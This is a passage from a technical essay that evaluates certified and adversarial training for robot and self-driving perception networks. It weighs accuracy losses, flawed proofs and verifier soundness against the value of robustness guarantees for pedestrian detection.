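
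The researchers wanted proof that the network never chooses a forward command when something is directly in front of the robot. Instead of a small set around one recorded scan, their guarantee covers large regions of possible scans, which they call safety domains. With distances in metres, one version has a domain like this for each of 240 rays in the middle of the scan:

D_i = { x : 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 0.2, and 0 ≤ x_j ≤ 3 for every other ray j }

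The domain contains every scan in which ray i hits something within 20 cm, whatever the other rays measure up to 3 metres. A proof over this domain is a stronger kind of guarantee than a local robustness certificate, because engineers can complete it once, before the robot drives, and it rules out a wrong command instead of only showing that the command is stable.

The formula describes safety level 2. Level 1 is weaker, because it applies only when three neighbouring rays all measure 20 cm or less. Level 3 is stricter, because the other rays can measure up to 4 metres. Training minimised the ordinary loss plus a weighted worst-case loss over the domains, and IBP gave an upper bound on the worst case. This part of the work is certified training, despite the paper's title.

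| Guarantee | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to follow a person around boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed in the same two places and also at a gate. The conventionally trained network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. Certified training removed that fault.

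Seven runs per network is a small sample. If two failures occurred at random among the 14 runs of the conventional and level 1 networks, both would be in the level 1 runs 23% of the time. The steady decline over three levels is better evidence than any single comparison.

The training accuracies suggest that the networks failed for different reasons. At levels 1 and 2, the networks still fitted the training scans almost perfectly but generalised poorly to new ones. The level 3 network could not fit even the training scans. Its training accuracy of 57.3% is very close to 4/7, or 57.1%. With equal numbers of scans for each command, a network would get that score by labelling every "stay" and backward scan correctly and never driving forward. The level 3 network may have satisfied its rule this way, which would explain why it failed even the simplest scenario.

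### Did the rule make the loss unavoidable?

IBP starts from far wider intervals here than in the image benchmarks. At ε = 2/255, a pixel's interval covers about 1.6% of the possible values. In a level 2 domain, the intervals for 540 of the 541 rays run all the way from 0 to 3 metres.

Suppose a simple network added up the 240 front distances and drove forward when the total exceeded a cutoff. With one ray at 0.2 metres and the others at 3, the total is 717.2, so the cutoff must be at least that high to keep the robot from driving forward. If a person's legs shorten two rays to 1 metre, the total is at most 716, so the robot stays put and could never follow anyone.

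A better network is easy to design, however. It has a hidden unit ReLU(0.3 − x_j) for each front ray and adds a large multiple of these units to the score for "stay". An object within 20 cm makes at least one unit 0.1 or more, which outweighs any forward score if the multiple is large enough. IBP can prove this, because each unit depends on one ray and all the contributions are positive. When every front ray is longer than 30 cm, the units are zero and the robot drives as before. A network can therefore satisfy the rule and still follow someone a metre away, but training did not find one.

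### Where the errors occur

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error by where a controller's loss exceeds a threshold η:

- A transient error is isolated. The loss is above η for one input and below it for every other input within a small distance.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a controller always steers too far left.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs. The average loss is above η inside the region and below η outside it.

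If a pedestrian detector misses someone in a single frame, it may do no harm, because a car travelling at 30 km/h covers less than a metre between frames taken a tenth of a second apart. But if the detector misses everyone in a certain kind of shadow, it will keep missing a pedestrian for as long as they are in that shadow. In three seconds the car covers 25 metres, more than the 22 metres that Feifel and colleagues estimate it needs for an emergency stop.

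According to the paper's theorem on conditional errors, a network trained with safety domains has an average loss outside the domains at least as high as inside them. The loss inside cannot exceed a threshold δ, because training stops only when the worst-case bound is at or below δ. The proof's conclusion that the average loss outside is at least δ depends on the assumption that the ordinary training loss is at least δ.

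The stated assumption is too weak for that last step because it requires only that δ be no larger than the total training loss, which includes the safety term. Suppose δ is 0.10, the ordinary loss is 0.02 and the weighted safety term is 0.09. The total of 0.11 satisfies the assumption, yet the average loss could be 0.02 outside the domains and 0.05 inside, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works if the ordinary loss alone is at least δ, but that may not have been true of the level 1 network, which labelled 99.7% of its training scans correctly. The theorem also compares two regions for a single network, so it cannot show that certified training raised the loss in either region.

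A second argument makes that comparison and concludes that the added errors lie near the edges of the safety domains. It assumes that inputs farther apart than some distance K do not affect each other's loss, and that retraining by itself changes nothing. If certified training makes the network worse on some scan, the scan must then be within K of a domain. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports the version given here.)

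The first assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. K can be any positive number, so "near the edge" could include every scan the robot takes. The assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, which use the same weights for every input.

The experiment is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, which Lechner and colleagues interpret as failing close to the edge of a safety domain. But the safety domains forbid only forward commands, so a network that had become less likely to drive forward in general would fail in the same way. Plotting the errors against the distance to the nearest obstacle would help separate the two explanations. In this task, the edge is never far away. With a person one metre ahead, shortening a single ray by 80 cm is enough to put the scan inside a level 2 domain.

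For a pedestrian detector, the edges of the perturbation sets would be even harder to locate, because the sets would be small and scattered around all the training images. Lechner and colleagues argue that training on such sets can cause transient and systematic errors. Their proof shows only that both types fit the definition of a conditional error, with a region that contains one input for a transient error and all inputs for a systematic one. Engineers therefore cannot assume that the extra misses would occur only in situations they could predict and avoid.

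### The camera network, and a second attempt

The robot's other network, the image classifier ResNet50, recognises the hand gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following a person. Lechner and colleagues trained it on attacked images, without certificates, so its results apply only to adversarial training. With training radii of 0, 1 and 2 steps on the 8-bit scale, it labelled 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9% of unaltered validation images correctly. Over seven scenarios, it triggered 2, 2 and 18 wrong switches. The 18 were spread over all seven scenarios, which the researchers take as a sign of transient errors.

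Part of this loss arose because they adjusted only the network's last few layers. At a radius of 2, the network resisted the attack on just 32.5% of the training images. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained all the layers and reached 98.7% accuracy on unaltered validation images at the same radius. But on new photographs from another time and place, accuracy was 93.5% with conventional training and 76.0% with adversarial training. Most of this loss had not shown up on the original validation images, which were taken alongside the training images.

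The largest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not show this loss. It scored 85.9% on the new photographs after conventional training and 89.6% after adversarial training at a radius of 2, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The best conventionally trained network, a smaller transformer, scored 94.1%.

The follow-up covered three tasks with 435 networks, or 456 in a later version. It used adversarial training for gestures and simulated driving, but returned to IBP for the LiDAR follower. With about 16 times as many parameters as before, and averaged over five training runs, the follower's validation accuracy was:

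| Guarantee | Original width | Four times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| Level 1 | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Level 3 | 51.8% | 53.9% |

At level 2, the wide network reached 78.5%, which was 6.7 points below the unconstrained network. The gap in the first study was 11.3 points. Smoother activation functions made certified training worse, and a stronger penalty on large weights did not improve it.

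Lechner and colleagues estimate that the robot needs accuracy above 80%, which no certified network reached on average. That threshold is uncertain because the first study tested no network between 76.8% and 84.7% on the robot, and the follow-up measured only validation accuracy. The wide level 1 and level 2 networks have accuracies in this range and might complete more scenarios than the originals. Newer methods such as MTL-IBP might also help. However, in image classification they improved results least at large radii, and the safety domains are very large.

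### Simulated driving in four conditions

The driving task is closer to road use. A network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a 160 × 48 pixel camera image, and the prediction steers a simulated car. Lechner and colleagues trained the networks on a human driver's recordings from summer and winter, then tested them on separate recordings from those seasons and on autumn and night scenes. The table gives crashes per 100 drives, where a crash means leaving the road. The training radius ε is in 8-bit steps, and ε = 0 is conventional training.

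| Condition | Network | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Convolutional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Summer | Transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Winter | Convolutional | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
| Winter | Transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Autumn | Convolutional | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Autumn | Transformer | 0 | 43 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
| Night | Convolutional | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
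| Night | Transformer | 68 | 69 | 80 | 81 | 64 |

The autumn results are the most worrying. At the smallest radius, adversarial training caused no crashes in summer and almost none in winter, but in autumn the convolutional network went from 1 crash to 30 and the transformer from 0 to 43. A manufacturer who tested only in the seasons used for training would have concluded that adversarial training did not make the networks drive worse. The night results are less informative because the conventionally trained networks already crashed often.

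Larger networks helped mainly in familiar conditions. At ε = 8 in winter, a convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters crashed 20 times, compared with 51 for one with 440,000. In autumn, the larger network crashed 86 times, about as often as the smaller one.

Each of these figures comes from one trained network, so small differences may be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 1 crash to 30, however, because crashes increased in all five designs tested, by between 13 and 44. The drives also included no attacks, so the tests did not measure how many crashes robustness would prevent. Lechner and colleagues' conclusion that the side effects outweigh the improvements therefore depends on attacks being rare.

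We can't tell from these results whether certified training would cause more crashes. It lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers more than adversarial training does, which suggests that it might. The one published comparison on a steering network found a much smaller drop.

### Certified geometric training on a steering task

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, replaced the usual perturbation set with rotations, shifts and similar changes to the whole image. For steering, the set contains every rotation of the camera image by up to 2° in either direction. Their method, certified geometric training, takes a tiny interval around a random angle in this range. It calculates how far each pixel value can vary within that interval, then passes these pixel ranges through the network with IBP.

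The network outputs a steering angle, so no class has to win. The loss instead measures how far the prediction and its two bounds are from the true angle y:

L = κ · (prediction − y)² + (1 − κ) · [ (lower bound − y)² + (upper bound − y)² ] / 2

Suppose the true angle is 10°, the prediction is 11° and the bounds are 8° and 15°. With κ = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 25)/2 = 7.75. Most of it comes from the upper bound, so training mainly pulls that bound towards 10°. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during training.

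To certify an image, the verifier divides the 4° range into 4,000 pieces, bounds the steering angle for each and combines the results. The researchers used Udacity's collection of driving scenes, reduced to 66 × 200 pixels:

| Training | Mean error | Certified error | Average width of certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Regular with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
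| Certified geometric training | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The certified error is the mean distance from the true angle to the certified upper limits or to the certified lower limits, whichever mean is larger. A figure near 97° for the regular network means the bounds are so loose that they exclude almost no angle. The network's true worst-case error is probably much smaller, since its training included rotated images.

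Certified training reduced the ordinary error by 12% compared with regular training, which Yang, Laurel and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Dropout, a simpler method, reduced it by 20%. The certified network's error is therefore about half a degree, or 11%, higher than the dropout network's. This difference is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to certified training, because a manufacturer would not choose an overfitted network as the alternative. Combining the two methods might close the gap, but nobody has reported doing so.

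The narrow pixel intervals also limited the loss of accuracy. A single angle describes a rotation, so the range of angles can be cut into very small pieces. During training, the average pixel interval was 0.0028 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.7 of an 8-bit step. By comparison, every interval is four steps wide at ε = 2/255. Results with the same method on CIFAR-10 also suggest that width matters. A classifier reached a clean accuracy of 80.5% with intervals averaging 0.0003, and one of the same design reached 70.1% with intervals averaging 0.009.

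Interval width can't be the whole explanation, though. On Tiny ImageNet, certified training against rotations of up to 5° used an average interval of 0.0022, slightly narrower than in the steering task. Clean accuracy was only 26.0%, compared with about 48% for a conventionally trained seven-layer network of similar design in CTBENCH.

The task may explain the remaining difference. A classifier must keep the correct class ahead of 199 others throughout the interval, whereas a slightly wider steering range raises the loss only a little. IBP also restricts a network less severely when it has one output. In two-layer linear networks, the sign limits discussed earlier arise only with several outputs, so each input's effect on a single output can have any sign. A pedestrian detector has many outputs and makes sharp decisions about whether an object is present, so in these ways it is more like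 the classifier than the steering network.

### Low steering error and safe driving

The Udacity test measured errors on stored images, and such errors don't predict driving performance well. Two networks can each be off by 5° on average, one alternating between too far left and too far right and the other always too far left. The first might stay roughly in its lane while the second drifts out of it.

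Recent work on driving networks supports this concern. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of training in reconstructed street scenes, reports that scores on stored driving data only weakly reflect closed-loop ability. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues left a learned planner unchanged and improved only how the car adjusts and carries out its plans. Collisions over 220 simulated routes fell from 117 to 97, although the planner's error on stored data stayed the same.

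The Udacity result is also more like the summer and winter tests than the autumn one, because the regular and certified networks were both tested on images from the same collection as the training data. A steering network could do well on such a test and still drive off the road in a season missing from its training data.

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined certified training with closed-loop driving. They trained camera-based controllers for a taxiing aircraft and a lane-following car in simulators, and for a real car at one-tenth scale. They first trained a separate network to generate camera images from the vehicle's position, heading and ten numbers representing variations such as lighting. A verifier then bounded how far the vehicle could stray from the centre line over several steps,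 for every image the generator could produce. Training reduced that bound while keeping the controller close to a conventionally trained one.

They report that the controllers kept their ordinary performance in all three settings, measured by how closely each vehicle followed its line over 200 steps from 100 starting positions. This is the best evidence so far that certified training need not make a vehicle drive worse. However, the images were greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels, too coarse to show most pedestrians.

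The guarantee also requires that the generator can produce something close to every real camera image. Even then, it is partly statistical. Under the formula used by Ma and colleagues, proving all 2,000 sampled starting states safe would give 95% confidence that at least 97% of all starting states are safe for the number of steps checked.

Other recent robot studies verify a network after training instead of training it on bounds. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) checks a LiDAR-guided robot this way, taking an average of 2.5 seconds per state. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) enforced an obstacle rule much like the one in the 2021 experiment. They verified a small network that selects the robot's actions and added a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions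 where the proof doesn't apply.

In 18 runs on a real robot, the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero, and the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without it. In simulated indoor navigation, the shield lowered the success rate from 73.1% to 71.3% for one controller and from 80.1% to 68.2% for another. Enforcing a rule outside the network can therefore lower the success rate too, but the robot could still drive.

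### What carries over to a road vehicle

The crash counts and completion rates are weak evidence of how many pedestrians a certified detector would miss. The simulated cars only had to stay on the road, and the LiDAR robot chose among seven commands after training on fewer than 3,000 scans. A road vehicle would have far more training data, several sensors and other software to check its plans.

Training may also lead to different kinds of error in the robot and in a pedestrian detector. The robot's rule forbids driving forward, so training pushes the network towards staying put. Its scores count any failure to follow the person, including a harmless stop. In a pedestrian detector, the imbalance between background and people is more likely to push the network towards reporting nothing, so the car would keep driving when it should brake.

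The dependence on testing conditions is more likely to carry over to certified training. In both gesture recognition and simulated driving, performance fell slightly on familiar images and much more on images from another time or place. Both results come from adversarial training, but certified training also prevents a network from relying on features it would otherwise use, and some of these may be features that still work in unfamiliar conditions. A certified pedestrian detector would therefore need testing in weather, lighting and cities that were absent from its training data.

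Researchers could test this on the simulated car first. The baseline steering network has 440,000 parameters, small enough to train with IBP at a radius of 1 or 2. Researchers could then test the trained network in the same four conditions, with and without attacks, alongside networks trained conventionally and adversarially.

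## What is the guarantee worth on the road?

A local robustness certificate covers few of the reasons a car might fail to detect a pedestrian. It covers faint changes to pixel values, such as weak sensor noise or slight tampering with the camera's signal, but not fog, darkness or a parked van that hides someone's legs. Researchers disagree about whether protection against faint changes is worth having. They mostly debate its value for security and draw most of their evidence from image classifiers.

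### Would an attacker use faint noise?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the usual attack scenario matches no real threat. In that scenario, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change each pixel value by at most ε, and wins if the network then mislabels it. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to keep their changes invisible, and found none. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate visible changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch.

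"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker could compute a subtle pattern that makes a car misread the sign, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be much easier. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Similarly, someone who can alter the camera's digital signal could probably erase a pedestrian from the picture, and a guarantee that only covers small pixel changes (a small ε) doesn't protect against that.

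In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend the study of small changes. (ℓp is a family of measures of the size of a change, including the largest change in any pixel value.) They see stability under such changes as a minimum requirement for safe use. Nobody can formally describe every image that looks the same to a person, so a proof needs a simpler, mathematically defined set. Researchers can adapt the methods to other sets, as they did with rotations for the steering network in the previous section. Mangal and colleagues add that if meaningless noise changes a network's answer, the network is relying on something other than the object, which is a flaw even if nobody attacks.

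This is a good reason to study certificates, but it doesn't identify a danger on the road that they reduce. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. They tested an adversarially trained digit classifier that resisted every known attack within a radius of 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, without limiting the size of the change, the classifier failed on every image. One straight line drawn across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

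### Can a less accurate network be more secure?

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network will mislabel an ordinary image. A defence that increases ordinary errors makes this attack more likely to succeed. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the AD-CERT network trained at 2/255 makes more than twice as many mistakes as the conventional one, so the conventional network is safer against an attacker who cannot alter pixels. On the road, a detector can fail in the same way without an attacker, by missing someone in an ordinary street scene.

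Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Images altered by a simple one-step attack are a tiny share of all possible images, yet most undefended networks misclassify them. He would choose between networks by estimating the conditions they will face. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a robust network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

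Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when images of different classes are far enough apart, as Yang and colleagues found they are in standard datasets. They also cite Leino's result about networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, such as LipSSD. For any well-separated data, some function classifies every image correctly, and its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant gives the exact distance to the nearest image with a different label. If the margin is 6 and the constant is 2, the distance is 3, so certifying the image takes a single division. But they acknowledge that a network would need extra capacity to approximate this function and that training may not find it. The accuracy loss might therefore be temporary, but that doesn't help a manufacturer who has to choose a detector now.

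Mangal and colleagues also argue that making the perception network more robust could make the whole vehicle safer. They infer this from two findings. More accurate perception allowed stronger safety guarantees in formal studies of camera-guided systems, and networks tend to be more accurate on images where they are locally robust.

The inference that accurate perception strengthens the guarantees is weak. Accuracy and robustness can go together without one causing the other, because some images may simply be easy. A clear photograph of a ship, for example, is easy to label, and small disturbances are unlikely to change that label. If accuracy does strengthen the guarantees, a training method that lowers accuracy could weaken them.

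### Can a wrong answer carry a certificate?

A certificate shows how far an image is from any image that the network would label differently. Researchers often call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this is true only if the network's label is correct and the image has not already been attacked. On the road, where no correct label is available, an attacked image with a wrong label can still have a valid certificate. The certificate therefore doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image.

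Mangal and colleagues consider a system that checks every image during use and withholds its answer when the proof fails. They prove that any answer the system does give is the one the network would have given without the attack. This seems to contradict the result from Cullen and colleagues, but the theorem assumes that the attacker changed the image by no more than the radius of the check, and Cullen and colleagues allow larger changes.

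Suppose an image is three 8-bit steps from the nearest image with a different label, and the system checks every image at a radius of two steps. The outcome depends on how far the attacker moves the image towards that other label:

- After two steps, the label is still correct, but the boundary is only one step away, so the proof fails.
- After four steps, the label is wrong and the boundary is one step behind, so the proof fails again.
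- After six steps, the image may be three steps past the boundary, and the wrong label can receive a certificate.

The check therefore gives some protection beyond its own radius. If the original image had the correct label and a certificate at radius ε, no image within 2ε of it can have a certificate for a wrong label. Otherwise, the image halfway between the two would be within ε of both and would need two different labels.

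The harder problem is what the car should do when a proof fails. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a system could reject the image or ask a person to look at it, but a car at 50 km/h can hardly wait for a reply. They also note that an attacker can make the proof fail. If the car braked after every failed proof, an attacker could use faint noise to stop it in traffic.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search for errors, so they recommend giving access only to trusted users. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but think companies are likely to end up with "security theatre". A vehicle manufacturer, for example, might leave out a second sensor because the detector is certified.

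### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

One clear advantage of certificates over adversarial training is that they don't depend on any particular attack. Gilmer and colleagues report that later attacks showed 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had claimed. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if the correct label never changes within the radius ε, certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within that radius. No such attack can therefore bring the AD-CERT network below its certified accuracy on the test images, whereas a future attack within the same radius might lower the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack.

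Proof ends the contest between attackers and defenders only for attacks that stay within the certified radius, and a new attack doesn't have to. Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can measure the size of a change differently. At ε = 2/255, the certificate covers a change of two steps in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but not a change of three steps in a single value. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes, the uncovered change is about 37 times smaller than the covered one.

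### Which road hazards fit within the radius?

Most natural hazards don't respect the limit either. The table sorts common ones by what they do to pixel values.

| Hazard | Effect on the image | Does a certificate at 2/255 or 8/255 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor noise | Small independent changes everywhere | Often at 8/255, rarely at 2/255 |
| Compression | Small changes in smooth areas, larger ones at edges | Only if very mild |
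| Fog | Shifts large areas towards grey | Only the faintest haze |
| Night | Lowers brightness and adds noise | No |
| Occlusion | Replaces part of the pedestrian | No |
| Unusual clothing | Produces a different scene, not an altered image | No |
| Patches and stickers | Large changes in a small area | No |

Sensor noise fits the certified set best, but a single pixel value can take an image outside it. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one 8-bit step, which is hardly visible. After rounding, about 1.2% of values change by three steps or more. In a street scene of 1024 × 2048 pixels, that is about 78,000 of the 6.3 million values, so a certificate at 2/255 would not cover the image. A certificate at 8/255 would cover practically every image with this noise.

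Fog changes pixel values much more. A common model mixes the colour of each pixel with the grey of the air. If the air contributes 10% and has a brightness of 200, a dark coat with a brightness of 40 becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 200 = 56. Even this light fog changes the pixel by 16 steps, twice the limit at 8/255. If dusk halves a pixel's brightness from 100 to 50, the change is 50 steps. Even slight camera vibration can exceed the limit. Gilmer and colleagues note that people barely notice a one-pixel shift in an image, but it can change the values along every sharp edge a lot.

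Researchers could define other perturbation sets for some of these hazards. Haze of uniform density, for example, can be described by one number, like the rotation angle for the steering network. Occlusion and unusual clothing are harder because no short list covers everything that might stand in front of a person or everything a person might wear. For those hazards, the car depends on the detector recognising people it has not seen before, and certified training may make the detector worse at that.

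### Would a certificate have helped in Tempe?

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, changed the classification several times, and never identified her as a pedestrian.

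Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held back braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

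Certified training might not have prevented the changing labels, because a certificate covers small changes to a single reading, not the differences between one reading and the next. The car covered about two metres every tenth of a second, so successive readings could differ by far more than ε. "Vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" could each have had a valid certificate when the system chose it. The system also relied largely on lidar to classify her, and a proof about camera pixels would not have applied to those readings.

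A check running in the car might have helped indirectly. An object whose label keeps changing may be close to the boundary between classes, where proofs tend to fail, and the car could have slowed down after repeated failed proofs. But the software could have noticed the changing labels without any proof. Keeping her earlier positions when the label changed would have addressed the problem more directly.

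### Benefits besides the proof

Certified training can also help with changes that its certificates don't cover. Mao and colleagues tested their CTBENCH classifiers on digits with 15 kinds of corruption and on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The training data included none of these corruptions. Compared with conventional training, certified training made the networks more resistant to noise, blur and pixelation, but not to changes in brightness or contrast. Mao and colleagues suggest that training for robustness helps mainly with images close to the originals, whereas a change in brightness moves the whole image further from the original.

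Each score is relative to the network's own clean accuracy, so a higher score doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Suppose that on blurred CIFAR-10 images, the conventional network keeps 85% of its clean accuracy and the MTL-IBP network trained at 2/255 keeps 95%. The MTL-IBP network's accuracy would still be lower, at 74.9% compared with 77.6%. The MTL-IBP network trained at 8/255 would be less accurate than the conventional one even if blur didn't reduce its accuracy at all, unless the conventional network lost more than 40% of its clean accuracy. On digits, the networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, so a higher relative score does mean fewer mistakes.

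For a car, the benefit might be a detector that works better with a noisy sensor or a slightly blurred lens. Certified training did not help with changes in brightness and contrast, which are the main effects of fog and night. Adversarial training also improved resistance to noise and blur, and Mao and colleagues think that certified training often restricts a network more than ordinary corruptions require. An engineer who wanted only this resistance might therefore get it from adversarial training and lose less clean accuracy.

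Certified training can sometimes improve resistance to attacks as well. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared IBP with adversarial training on a seven-layer network, testing the networks with AutoAttack and averaging the results over five training runs. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

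| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| Adversarial, ten-step attack | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| Adversarial, five-step attack | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |

At 8/255, IBP is almost 11 points behind ten-step adversarial training. The two are about level at 16/255, and IBP is slightly ahead at 24/255. That advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, so it may depend on having few classes. It also has little practical value, since a network that is right 17% of the time under attack is not much better than guessing among ten classes.

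The last row shows a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but loses nearly all resistance to stronger ones. De Palma and colleagues found that adding an IBP term to the training loss can prevent it. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, this raised accuracy under attack from 0.23% to about 15%. One-step attacks take much less computation than ten-step ones, so certified training could reduce the computation needed for robust training. However, the settings that gave the most resistance to attack also lowered clean accuracy considerably.

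### Proofs for test images and proofs in traffic

A published certified accuracy describes test images, and extending it to new images takes a statistical argument. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. With 10,000 test images and a certified accuracy of 65.08%, it gives 95% confidence that certified accuracy on new images is at least 63.9%. This holds only if the new images come from the same source as the test images and nobody used the test images to choose the network's settings. Researchers in this field often do use them that way, and a car meets streets, weather and people that its test set doesn't represent.

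Running a verifier in the car would avoid this problem, since each proof would apply to the image the camera had just taken. But the verifier would have to be fast, and fast verifiers can prove little about the most accurate certified networks. Mao and colleagues compared IBP with a complete verifier on CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The last two columns show the share of test images proven correct and stable.

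| Training | Clean accuracy | Proven by IBP alone | Proven with the complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 64.41% |

The complete verifier is far too slow to run while the car is driving, and IBP alone yields almost no proofs for the MTL-IBP network. A manufacturer who wanted proofs while driving would have to choose something like the IBP network, which is 23.8 points less accurate than the conventional one. The MTL-IBP network is 12.5 points less accurate, but its proofs are practical only before the car leaves the factory. Much of the recent progress in clean accuracy has come from networks that need slow verifiers, so it doesn't help with proofs while driving.

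Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz-based certificates for use in real time. Engineers can calculate the network's Lipschitz constant in advance, and each check then takes little more than the division described earlier. But the calculation has to be right. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports two bugs and a rounding flaw in a published certifier of this type. One bug made the certifier calculate far too small a constant for a specially prepared network. The researchers then found successful attacks on 8,682 test images that the certifier had certified as robust.

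### From the proof to the car's computer

Even a verifier without such bugs may prove something about a different network from the one in the car. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the network as a mathematical function from the program that runs on a particular computer. The program rounds its results, so the order of additions matters. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up many thousands of numbers, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from the verifier.

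Szász and colleagues showed how much this can matter by hiding such sums inside digit classifiers. Each sum changed the network's answers depending on the computer's precision or its order of addition. One network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when the same software processed ten at once.

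They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks. All ten, including the verifier that Mao and colleagues used for CTBENCH, missed both the switch that depended on precision and the best-hidden switch that depended on the order of addition. However, none of the eight computing environments tested had triggered the second switch.

These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show that an honestly trained detector would fail on a different chip. In an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly for images very close to the decision boundary. The experiments are more worrying for a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe.

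Engineers can close this gap, but doing so restricts how they build the car's computer. Szász and colleagues explain that interval bounds remain valid if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point and keeps rounding errors within known limits. The manufacturer would have to repeat the proofs whenever a new chip or software update changed the arithmetic.

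## When would the guarantee outweigh the loss?

A certified detector makes a car safer only if attacks inside its certified set are common enough to make up for the additional people it misses in ordinary traffic. Based on results from small photographs at ε = 2/255, about one encounter in six would have to involve such an attack. The figure could be far lower on the road if the additional misses don't last from one image to the next, because a car sees each pedestrian in many successive images and may need to detect them in only one.

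### A break-even rule

Call each occasion on which a car has to notice a pedestrian an encounter. In a share q of encounters, someone has altered the camera image in the worst way that the perturbation set allows. A network has a clean miss rate m when nobody has altered the image, and a worst-case miss rate f when the worst permitted change is present. Its overall miss rate is:

overall miss rate = (1 − q) · m + q · f

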